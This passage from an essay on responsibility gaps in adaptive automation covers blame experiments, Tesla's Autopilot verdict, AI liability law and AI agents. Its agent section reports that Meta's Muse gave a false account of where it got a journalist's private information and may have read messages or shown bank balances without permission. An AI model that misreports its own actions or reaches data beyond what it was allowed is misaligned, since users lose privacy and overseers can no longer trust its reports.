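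Even if nobody controlled what the machine did, people still decided to sell it and use it. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He treats this as a separate point, but it is arguably the best reply to his argument.

Another of his examples is a robot pet that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. Suppose that each robot has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring a child and that the company sells a million of them. The chance of at least one injury is

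1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

Before it sells any robots, the company can therefore know that an injury is more likely than not. It can't claim ignorance just because it did not know which child would be hurt.

The company can be responsible for releasing the robot without being to blame for the injury. If it tested the robot well, warned parents and had good reason to think the benefits justified the risk, it may have done nothing wrong, in which case nobody deserves blame. This also happens with machines that don't learn. Matthias gives the example of a remotely controlled Mars vehicle lost in a sandstorm, and accepts that nobody is at fault and that society bears the cost.

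The psychologist Dietrich Manzey took a similar view of some automation surprises in *Matters of Ethics, Trust, and Potential Liability for Autonomous Systems* (2016), written with Brill, Bliss and colleagues. He thought it was a mistake to ask which individual is accountable when a well-designed airliner with a well-trained crew crashes because of a combination of events that nobody could have anticipated. If anyone is accountable, in his view, it is the society that chose to use the technology. He also held that society's approval does not excuse the engineers, who share accountability for what they choose to build.

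These two positions are compatible only if the first is limited to cases where the engineers took care. A company has an interest in describing its accidents as unforeseeable, so someone outside the company should judge whether they were.

### Four gaps instead of one

In 2021 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued that writers had been using "responsibility gap" for four different problems. Suppose a public hospital uses the health-advice system, a doctor passes on its recommendation to exercise, and the patient is injured.

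| Gap | What is missing | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | A person who can explain their own part to those affected | The doctor cannot tell the patient why the advice seemed right |
| Public accountability | An institution that can explain its decisions to the public | The hospital cannot tell inspectors how the system reached its advice |
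| Active responsibility | People who know their duties to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry them out | Nobody thought it was their job to check what the system had learned |

Matthias's argument is about the first gap, and closing it may leave the others open. If the hospital dismisses the doctor, the patient still has no explanation. If engineers make the system easier to explain, the doctor can answer the patient's questions, but there may still be nobody to blame. The fourth gap is probably the most useful to work on because it opens before the injury, when people can still prevent it.

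Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose to address all four through meaningful human control, a phrase that became prominent in debates about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven had developed a version of the idea in 2018. It has two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the relevant people. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for what it does.

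Neither condition requires a person to operate the system directly. A pacemaker could meet both if it responds to the patient's medical needs and a doctor who understands the device chose it for her. A replanning autopilot fails the tracking condition if it descends across another aircraft's path because its model left out traffic, even if the pilot approved the route. In the Lion Air crash, nobody in the cockpit could have met the tracing condition, because the pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

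This is a better test than asking whether a person is in the loop, but it is hard to apply. A regulator would have to decide whose reasons count and how much a person has to understand. A doctor might know that the advice system does well on average without knowing when it fails, and the conditions do not settle whether that much understanding is enough.

### Do the gaps exist, and do they matter?

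Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology creates no responsibility gap. He sees responsibility as a flexible practice that includes asking for reasons and correcting behaviour as well as blaming, and he thinks it can extend to new kinds of machine. After the patient's injury, people can question the hospital, demand changes from the developer and correct the system. This is a good reply to the claim that no responsibility remains once blame is gone, but it is less persuasive to someone who wants to know who deserves blame, since correcting a machine does not show who does.

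In 2022, Peter Königs challenged those who believe in responsibility gaps to say more clearly when the gaps occur and why they would be bad. One worry is about consequences, for example that companies will be careless if nobody can blame them. But society can give companies reasons to be careful without settling who deserves blame, by making them pay for the harm their products cause. Another worry is about war, where some philosophers think it must be possible to hold somebody responsible for each death. Königs found neither worry convincing.

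His challenge works best against the culpability gap. A payment can compensate the injured patient and make the hospital more careful, but it doesn't give her the doctor's reasons for that advice. The two accountability gaps would therefore still matter even if nobody minded having no one to blame.

### Blaming the nearest person

When an automated system fails, people also sometimes wrongly blame a person who had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By absorbing the blame, the person protects the system and the company behind it.

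Elish and Tim Hwang traced this pattern through the history of automated flight. Courts and the public continued to treat the pilot as the person responsible even as autopilots took over more of the flying.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) lists three reasons why an operator's duties may exceed her influence. Her organisation may give her a duty without the power to carry it out, which researchers call a responsibility–authority double bind. She may have the power to act but be unable to use it well because she can't see what the machine is doing. Or she may have both the power and the information, but chance may leave her actions with very little effect on the outcome.

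The double bind is harder to recognise when the operator has an override she could not realistically have used than when she has none. A supervisor with three seconds to veto a recommendation formally has the final say, and after an accident she will be on record as not having vetoed it. An organisation can create this arrangement unintentionally by adding a person to satisfy a rule that requires one.

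Not every operator blamed for an accident is a moral crumple zone. A driver who ignores repeated warnings while watching a film has control and chooses not to use it. Blame should depend on whether the operator had a fair chance to prevent the harm, given the time, information and training she had.

Supervising a machine can also make people feel less responsible. Manzey mentions Mary Cummings's concern that an interface can act as a "moral buffer" between people and what they do through it, especially in weapons and medicine. An operator might therefore feel little responsibility for a decision that others later blame entirely on her.

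### Experiments on blame

Awad, Levine et al. (2020) tested whether people blame human drivers more than automated cars. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while one driver drove and a second monitored and could intervene. In some versions a person drove and a machine monitored, and in others they swapped roles. Participants rated each driver's blame on a 100-point scale, and in the first three studies they also rated how much each had caused the death.

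When the first driver was on a safe course and the second steered into a pedestrian, people mostly blamed the second, whether that driver was a person or a machine. The results were different when both made a mistake, the first by staying on course towards the pedestrian and the second by not intervening.

| Study | Participants | Scenario | Extra blame on the person, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
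| 1 | 786 | Two-driver cars, including some with two people or two machines | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | One person and one machine | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | The car could hit either five pedestrians or one | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles about the crash | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | As in study 4 | 2.6 |

The first study suggests that people blame a machine less when it shares the driving with a human. When two machines shared the driving, each got an average blame rating of 68. When the other driver was a human, the machine's rating fell to 57 if it was the first driver and 53 if it was the second, although it had done the same thing.

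The researchers warn that juries may be too lenient with carmakers when the person and the machine driving a car both make mistakes. Study 5 is the best guide because its participants most resemble the public, and it gives the smallest effect. Its figures imply average ratings of about 69 for the person and 67 for the machine, a difference that is statistically significant but a weak basis for predicting verdicts. The researchers also point out that 33 of 40 demographic subgroups blamed the person more. However, these are not 33 separate confirmations, because the same participant is counted in several subgroups, such as one for age and another for education.

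Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, found a much larger difference. They asked 250 people about a car that had driven itself without trouble for a long time, then met a situation it could not handle and told the driver to take over immediately. The driver failed to, and the car crashed. Depending on the version, the driver had been paying attention, looking for a podcast or reading the news, or daydreaming. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the driver's responsibility about 65 points higher than the car's and about 56 points higher than the manufacturer's.

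Participants recognised that distraction made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but they did not hold the driver less responsible or shift responsibility to the manufacturer. They judged a driver whose mind had wandered roughly as harshly as one who had chosen to read the news. Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, because people's minds predictably wander when they supervise a machine for a long time.

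Their question may have been too broad to show that. They asked about responsibility in general so that participants could consider its legal, causal, moral and role-based forms. Someone who rated the driver highly responsible may have meant only that watching the road was the driver's job, which was true. The same person could still have thought the driver deserved little blame for failing at a job few people could do.

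Other experiments found that people blame machines more. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people read stories in which either a person or a machine made a mistake that caused a crash, and they blamed the machine more for the same mistake. This need not conflict with the two-driver studies, because the driver in these stories had nobody to share the blame with. *People Blame a Vehicle’s Automated System More Than Its Driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, conflicts with those studies more directly. A team led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University studied cars that a person supervises, as Beckers and colleagues did, but found that people blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the driver.

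So people have no fixed tendency to blame the driver. Their answers seem to depend on how each story divides the work, and perhaps on who is answering. In nearly all of these stories, one driver supervises another or a driver acts alone. Meier, Wylie and Laham note in *Who's to Blame?* that little is known about how people assign blame when a person and a machine both act independently, which is closer to how a system with adaptive autonomy might work.

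### Measuring a person's share

Douer and Meyer tried to calculate how much a person contributes to what a system does. Their measure uses entropy, written H, which is the unpredictability of something in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1, and a coin that always lands on heads has an entropy of 0. For a machine that gives a warning or recommendation and a person who makes the final choice, the measure is

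responsibility = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

Y is the machine's output and Z is the final action. H(Z) measures how unpredictable the action is, and H(Z|Y) measures how unpredictable it remains to someone who knows Y. Douer and Meyer attribute that remaining uncertainty to the person.

Suppose that an alarm sounds in half of all cases and that the operator always obeys it. Anyone who knows whether the alarm sounded knows what she will do, so H(Z|Y) is 0 and so is her responsibility. Now suppose that she does the opposite of what the alarm indicates in a random 10% of cases. Then

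H(Z|Y) = −0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47

She still acts in half of all cases, so H(Z) is 1. Ignoring the alarm at random has therefore raised her responsibility from 0 to about 0.47.

The table compares this operator with some others. It assumes that the alarm is right 90% of the time and makes equal numbers of false alarms and misses.

| What the operator does | Responsibility score | Correct actions |
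|---|---|---|
| Always obeys the alarm | 0 | 90% |
| Always does the opposite | 0 | 10% |
| Overrides it in a random 10% of cases | 0.47 | 82% |
| Overrides it only when it is wrong | 0.47 | 100% |
| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 1 | 50% |

The score measures how far a person's actions vary independently of the machine's output. It therefore does not distinguish an expert who catches every error from someone who interferes at random. If every alarm happens to be right, it also does not distinguish an operator who obeys without thinking from one who checks each alarm and would have stopped a bad one. The score may be a reasonable measure of causal influence on average, but it does not measure the kind of control that matters for blame.

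Douer and Meyer present their measure as one of causal responsibility, not moral responsibility. Their main calculations assume a rational operator, who would not override an alarm at random, but real operators are less consistent. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the measure in two laboratory experiments in which people classified items with a computer's help. The predicted scores correlated strongly with scores calculated from people's behaviour and with how responsible people felt. The exception was people who were bad at the task and relied too little on a much better system, which made their scores higher than they should have been. A designer could therefore raise operators' scores by making them distrust a good system.

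The measure is more useful as a warning about rules that require a person in the loop. Douer and Meyer applied it to a simplified weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, while a person decides whether to fire. When the machine was more than twice as good as the person at telling the two apart, the person's measured share of responsibility fell below 20%. When it was more than three times as good, the share was close to zero. The person always made the final decision, but a rational person would nearly always follow a machine that was so much more accurate. The score was the same whether the weapon needed the person's approval or fired unless the person stopped it, though the model ignored how long the person had to decide.

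An older way of measuring causal responsibility gives a very different answer. It looks at a single event and asks how close a person came to making the difference, using the formula

responsibility = 1 ÷ (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's choice decided the outcome. If the weapon cannot fire without the operator's approval and she approves a strike on a civilian vehicle, her choice already decided the outcome, so N is 0 and her responsibility is 1, even if her average share by the entropy measure is close to zero.

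The older formula can also measure the responsibility of the people who released the system. If five managers vote unanimously to release it and three votes would have been enough, two others would have to change their votes before any one manager's vote became decisive. Each manager's responsibility is therefore 1/3, and the five values add up to more than 1. Because the total is not fixed, finding the operator responsible need not reduce anyone else's responsibility.

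Douer and Meyer object that this formula applies only to a known past event, whereas designers need to predict a person's average contribution. But their measure assumes that the system's behaviour does not change. If the behaviour does change, they suggest calculating the measure repeatedly to see whether it settles, which it might never do for a machine that keeps learning.

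## How does the law divide responsibility for systems that adapt?

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who also sued Tesla. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible for the crash and Tesla 33%.

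Until then, Tesla had not faced a significant finding of liability in a litigated Autopilot case, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. The 2019 Autopilot did not learn from McGee's driving, so *Benavides v. Tesla* is a case about fixed-capability automation. It is still a useful starting point because newer laws on adaptive systems change several of the rules that decided it.

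According to Tesla's motion for a new trial (Tesla, 2025), the claimants alleged three design defects: Autopilot let McGee use it on a road they considered unsuitable, it checked his attention through his hands on the wheel instead of with a camera, and its emergency braking did not respond to obstacles outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

One of their expert witnesses was Mary Cummings, who had earlier warned that an interface can act as a "moral buffer". In a podcast interview that Tesla attached to its motion, she said the car's vision system had detected both the end of the road and the parked vehicle, but the car neither alerted McGee nor braked. She also said drivers had been the scapegoat for Tesla's failures, which is close to Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. McGee is not a clear example of one, because he was pressing the accelerator, which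 overrode the cruise control, and he admitted he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention.

### From 33% of the fault to $243 million

The jury valued the claimants' losses at $129 million, including $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share is 33% of each sum.

| | Jury's valuation | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Death of Benavides Leon | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Injuries to Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
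| All compensatory damages | $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
| Total Tesla must pay | | $242.57 million |

Florida generally makes a defendant pay only for its own share of the fault, so the claimants could not collect McGee's 67%, about $86.4 million, from Tesla. Punitive damages are not divided this way because they punish the defendant instead of compensating the claimant. As a result, Tesla owes almost twice the claimants' entire loss, although the jury held it responsible for only a third. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla refused an offer to settle for $60 million, much less than it owes.

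Florida law caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, but the two sides disagree about which compensatory figure to use. The trial judge used the full $129 million, for a cap of $387 million. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written with other business groups to support Tesla's appeal, uses only Tesla's $42.57 million share. It also argues that the US Constitution may limit punitive damages to the amount of compensatory damages when compensatory damages are already large.

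| Limit on punitive damages | Punitive damages | Total Tesla would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Three times the full loss | $200 million (below the cap) | $242.57 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages allowed | $0 | $42.57 million |

The Chamber argues against using the full loss as the base by imagining a defendant who is 1% responsible for a $1 million loss. The defendant would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. The Chamber also cites *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds*, a 2023 decision in which the Florida Supreme Court compared a $16 million punitive award with the defendant's $150,000 share rather than the full $300,000 loss. That decision helps Tesla, but the award was more than 50 times either figure, so the choice of base mattered less than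 it does here.

### The appeal

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it. She found no new arguments in Tesla's motion (Carrier Management, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported Tesla's appeal in July (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The claimants answered in September that the jury had heard enough to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

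The Chamber's main objection is that the verdict works as an "innovation tax". The claimants said the Tesla needed a camera to watch its driver because it had Autopilot. Nobody claimed that every car in 2019 needed one, so Tesla might have avoided liability by leaving Autopilot out. Kang (2026), in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*, reports a similar complaint from a manufacturers' association, which said the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving.

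This objection doesn't account for how automation changes what drivers do. In the CD-changing experiment, people looked away most when they knew the car would take over steering. A car that steers itself may therefore need safeguards that an ordinary car does not, just as a power saw needs a guard that a handsaw does not. Florida's test for a defective product also depends on how safely the product performs when people use it in a "reasonably foreseeable manner", which can include some misuse.

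Tesla has a better argument about causation. It says tests of the most advanced cars of 2019 showed that none could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed. If that is right, better emergency braking might not have saved anyone. The other two alleged defects are harder to dismiss, because a camera or a restriction on where Autopilot worked would have affected McGee's driving before he reached the stop sign. But nobody can know whether either would have stopped him from reaching for his phone on the floor.

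Tesla's case against the punitive damages seems stronger than its case against its share of the fault. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), another Autopilot case, a Florida appeals court refused to allow a claim for punitive damages because the system met industry standards and Tesla had repeatedly warned against misusing it. The Eleventh Circuit has to apply Florida law, so to uphold the award it will need a reason to treat McGee's crash differently.

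### Who answers while the car drives itself

Autopilot is a level 2 system on the SAE scale, so the driver has to watch the road. At level 3, the driver can look away. In *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, Chesterman (2019) calls the step from level 2 to level 3 an inflection point for liability, but warns that the boundary may be unclear in practice.

His example is the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The car was nominally level 2, and its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to intervene. Police concluded that she had probably been watching a television show. With 1.3 seconds left before impact, or about 23 metres at 40 mph, the software determined that the car needed to brake hard. But Uber had disabled emergency braking to prevent erratic behaviour and had not designed the system to alert her. Vasquez later pleaded guilty to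 endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of a car authorised to drive itself is a "user-in-charge", who is immune from prosecution for how the car drives. The government can authorise a car only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. The user-in-charge remains responsible for other duties, such as having insurance and making sure that children wear seat belts.

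Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually its manufacturer or the developer of its software. This company must ensure that the car keeps meeting the self-driving test, including after updates. If the car breaks traffic law, the regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or withdraw the authorisation. The company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds required information, and the penalty is higher if this leads to a death or serious injury.

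If the car asks the user to take control, she has a set period to respond before her immunity ends and she can again be liable for how the car is driven. The research on takeovers showed that drivers may touch the wheel well before they understand the traffic. The Act partly addresses this by requiring an authorised car to give enough notice and to deal safely with a user who does not respond.

Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, a car's insurer compensates people injured in an accident the car caused while driving itself. The insurer pays first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, so injured people do not have to wait while the companies argue. The insurer can also limit what it pays an owner who knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update, so owners keep some responsibility for how the car changes.

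The immunity would not have protected McGee, because a car that needs constant supervision cannot pass the self-driving test. But the British Act makes it an offence to market a driver-assistance system in a way likely to make people think the car can drive itself, so a prosecutor could challenge a misleading name or advertisement before anyone crashed. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

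Germany has allowed conditional automation since 2017 but does not give drivers such broad immunity. Drivers may turn their attention away from the road but must stay ready to take over, and the car's registered keeper is liable to victims even when not at fault. Mercedes-Benz, which began selling its level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022, accepted that it could be liable if a fault in the system caused a crash while the driver was using it correctly, though product liability law would often have made it pay anyway.

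Few drivers have been able to test these rules. Drive Pilot worked only on certain motorways, under limited conditions, and in January 2026 Mercedes said it would leave the system out of the revised S-Class for the time being. But General Motors has announced a car for 2028 that will let drivers look away on motorways. Chesterman reported in 2019 that several manufacturers planned to skip level 3 because people make poor backup drivers. Liability is another reason to skip it, since a carmaker that lets drivers look away from the road can no longer blame them for doing so.

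### Barring the excuse that the machine acted alone

California has addressed the argument behind the responsibility gap more directly. Under its law AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Suppose the robot pet from Matthias's example runs into a child in San Francisco. Under AB 316, the company cannot escape liability by saying that the robot taught itself to gallop, but it can present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. It can argue that no careful engineer could have foreseen the galloping, which is the more serious part of Matthias's argument. In a negligence case, the child's family would still have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care.

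AB 316 therefore mainly removes a bad argument rather than creating a new duty. It is most useful against a defendant who wants to treat the machine as another wrongdoer. Without it, a jury might assign 40% of the fault to the robot, which has no money or insurance, and leave the family to bear that part of the loss.

It also leaves defendants free to blame one another. The company that trained the robot's software could say the toymaker had modified it badly, and the toymaker could say the parents had ignored the instructions. A small business that uses somebody else's AI has a fair complaint if the developer won't tell it how the system works. The business cannot defend itself by saying that the AI acted alone, but it may lack the information to show that the developer was at fault.

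### Products that keep learning after sale

The European Union has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not negligent. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states had to write it into national law.

The previous directive, from 1985, suited products that stayed the same after they left the factory. A manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect had probably not existed when it put the product on the market. That defence could well have protected the manufacturer of a car whose cruise control was safe at first but later learned to follow too closely.

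Under the new Directive, a court deciding whether such a car is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning or acquire new features. The manufacturer loses the old defence if the defect came from software, or from a missing safety update, within its control. Being able to send updates is enough to count as control. A recital, which guides how courts interpret the rules, states that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

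A substantial modification can also make the product count as new. Claims normally expire ten years after the manufacturer puts a product on the market. If a manufacturer sells a car in January 2027 and substantially modifies it with an update in January 2032, claims for harm from the modified car expire in January 2042 instead of January 2037. The same applies if the substantial modification results from continuous learning. If another company makes the modification outside the original manufacturer's control and puts the product back on the market, that company takes on a manufacturer's liability.

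The Directive also keeps a manufacturer fully liable to the victim when a third party, such as a driver, helped cause the harm. If a European court had found the car in *Benavides* defective and valued the losses at the same $129 million, Tesla would have owed all of it, rather than only a share, and could then have tried to recover part from McGee. In practice, European courts award much less for such injuries, and the Directive does not provide for punitive damages.

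Claimants may benefit as much from the rules on evidence. In *Benavides*, the two sides fought over crash data. Cummings said that Tesla had deleted the data and that an expert for the claimants had recovered it. Tesla replied that the judge had rejected the claim that the company withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. Under the Directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

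Such presumptions may become more important if cars start to learn from each other. In *When AI takes the wheel* (2026), De Vincenzi, Bodei and Matteucci distinguish today's software-defined vehicles, which mostly use pre-trained models within limits set during design, from a proposed class that would keep learning on the road. At a junction, these cars might work out signal timing and priority with the traffic lights. The researchers list explainable decisions as a feature of today's vehicles but not yet of the proposed ones. If two of the learning cars collided, an injured passenger could struggle to show which company's product had failed, or whether any single product had.

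The Directive still leaves manufacturers a defence that could reopen part of the gap. They can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under their control. Proving this is harder than proving that the company itself did not foresee the problem, but a manufacturer might argue that no known test could have revealed what its system would learn. The claimant could reply that the defect was the decision to let the system learn without adequate limits, which anybody could have discovered. Courts will have to decide which description of the defect to accept. Countries may also restrict the defence.

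### Approving a change before it happens

Liability rules apply mainly after somebody has been hurt. Regulators who approve products beforehand have a different problem, because their approval covers the version they examined. Medical software shows one way to handle this. Since December 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking the FDA again.

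One of the FDA's examples is software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient is becoming unstable. If the plan covers retraining the software to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies, the manufacturer can release the retrained version once it passes the agreed tests. If the new data also show that the software can predict instability 15 minutes before it begins, the manufacturer cannot advertise this ability under the same plan, because that would be a new medical claim and would need a new review.

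The line is sensible because the FDA has assessed the first kind of change but not the second. It also avoids a choice between freezing the software and reviewing every small improvement. But the tests in the plan need to measure more than average accuracy. The update in the 100-task example could pass a test of average accuracy because it made fewer errors overall, even though two of them were where nobody was checking. A better protocol would compare the versions case by case and identify which warnings nurses had learned to ignore.

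Approval can also affect a patient's right to sue. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks many claims under state law. Most AI devices reach the market by a less demanding route that usually leaves such claims available. For devices approved by the stricter route, it is unclear how far the ruling would block claims over a version that the manufacturer released years later under a change plan.

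The EU AI Act contains a similar idea for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling one, the provider (usually the developer) has to complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that alters the system's intended purpose, or one that was not planned in the first assessment and affects whether the system meets the requirements. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

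Responsibility can pass to whoever modifies a system. Suppose an employer buys applicant-ranking software and retrains it on its own hiring records. If this amounts to a substantial modification, the employer becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties, while the original developer loses that role for the modified system. This is fair if the employer understood the consequences of retraining, but less so if the software came with a "retrain" button and the developer did not explain them.

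The EU has postponed these rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force in July 2026, according to *The National Law Review*. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until December 2027, an employer could retrain the software without facing the Act's high-risk duties, though discrimination and data protection law would still apply. Even after the delay, most of those duties will not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have separate EU approval rules.

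### Frozen software in aircraft

Aviation regulators have been more cautious about systems that learn in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems whose models are trained and frozen before approval, and excludes those that continue to learn in flight. In a roadmap published the same year, the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly distinguished "learned" AI, which stays fixed during use, from "learning" AI, which does not. Both documents describe how the agencies intend to approach certification, but neither is binding.

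An autopilot that readjusted its constants K₁ and K₂ after every flight would be learning AI. Its developer could turn it into learned AI by collecting data from the whole fleet, training a new version on the ground and submitting it for approval. Pilots would get improvements more slowly, but they would all fly the same version, and investigators could rerun it after an accident. The manufacturer would also be unable to blame an accident on what one aircraft had learned on its own flights.

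The FAA's roadmap advises against treating AI as a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and use it. This fits existing practice, in which manufacturers show that their designs are safe, airlines maintain the aircraft and train the crews, and the captain has final authority over the flight. MCAS shows the risk of relying too heavily on this arrangement. The software did not change in service and the regulator had approved the aircraft, but the Lion Air captain had final authority over the flight without knowing that MCAS existed.

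Freezing the software also addresses only part of adaptive autonomy, because the replanning autopilot can surprise its engineers without any change to its code. A rule that separates AI that has finished learning from AI that is still learning would class the autopilot as the safer kind. The EU AI Act's special provision for systems that continue to learn would also not apply, because the autopilot's software does not change.

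### Who is left with the loss

For people with physical injuries, the European and British rules close much of the gap. If the galloping robot was defective, an injured child could recover compensation for its mistake without proving that anyone should have predicted it. That settles who pays, but does not show that anyone deserves blame. The British Act deliberately creates a small gap by protecting the user from prosecution without making the company guilty of dangerous driving in her place. A bereaved family may find a fine unsatisfying, but it would be worse to convict somebody for reading email in a car that the government had authorised to drive itself.

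Other rules mostly affect who is responsible. AB 316 stops a company from shifting responsibility to the machine, and the AI Act can shift it from the developer to a customer who changes the system. A large developer might encourage that shift to customers by writing its documentation so narrowly that almost any retraining counts as the customer's modification.

Manufacturers object that they should not have to pay for behaviour they could not have prevented. This objection is weakest when they can estimate the risk. If one robot in a million injures a child and each injury costs €2 million, the expected cost is €2 per robot, which the company can add to the price. The objection is stronger when the risk changes with every update, because an insurer has little basis for setting a premium. The manufacturer may then prefer to stop updating the product, which would prevent some useful improvements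 as well as dangerous changes.

Claimants, by contrast, complain that the new rules still leave too many people out. The EU Directive covers death, injury, property damage and some loss of data, but not financial loss on its own. The executive stranded by Matthias's learning lifts could not use it to recover the money he lost.

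## Do the findings carry over to AI agents?

Most of the evidence on surprise, trust and control comes from people working with fixed machines such as autopilots and cruise control. AI agents built on language models are a better test of adaptive autonomy because no engineer decides in advance which steps they will take for a particular request. The user types the request in ordinary language, and the agent plans the steps and carries them out with tools that let it search the web, edit files, run commands or send messages.

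According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when a machine acts without a new instruction, its operator doesn't fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback. An AI agent can meet all three conditions, though not in quite the same way as an autopilot.

### Surprises without modes

One request to an agent can lead to a long series of actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, works before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The typical stretch was about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. A programmer who notices something odd after 40 minutes has much the same problem as the 737 crew whose aircraft was following instructions they had entered before take-off. Some agents also start work without being asked. Muse, a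 personal assistant that Meta launched in September 2026, stores information about its user and later makes suggestions based on it.

A pilot can in principle learn every mode of an autopilot, but nobody can learn every action an agent might take. Something like a mode error is still possible, because an agent's state includes everything it has read or stored during the task. The request "Clean up this folder" might therefore lead it to rename files in one conversation and delete them in another. Rushby's search had to cover at most 16 combinations of states, but the text an agent works from can vary almost without limit. An update can also change how the agent responds to a familiar request.

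Another gap is that people making requests in ordinary language leave most of the limits unsaid. Someone who asks a colleague to book the cheapest flight to Rome does not expect to have to add "but don't cancel Tuesday's meeting to make it fit". If she gives an agent the same request, she relies on it to respect that unstated limit.

Users can get feedback from an agent by asking what it is doing, but the answer may be false. Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace* reports that Muse, Meta's agent, sent the journalist Jason Aten an article idea that drew on his private messages. When he asked where the information came from, Muse replied that it had read notifications on his screen. A Meta manager later acknowledged that this explanation was wrong. Meta says Muse can read messages only if the user has turned on two settings. Aten says he never gave it access, and it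 is still unclear who is right.

A mode label on a flight display may be easy to miss, but it normally shows the mode the autopilot is in. An agent's account of itself is text generated by the same model as the rest of its output. The Insider's *ИИ-агент Meta Muse без ведома пользователей читал их сообщения в Signal* summarises a Reuters investigation in which Meta employees complained that Muse had given them bank balances that were not theirs. Meta replied that many such cases were hallucinations, or information made up by the model. Reuters could not establish whether Muse had made up the balances or passed on other people's data, and presumably the employees couldn't tell either.

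### Twenty students and an email

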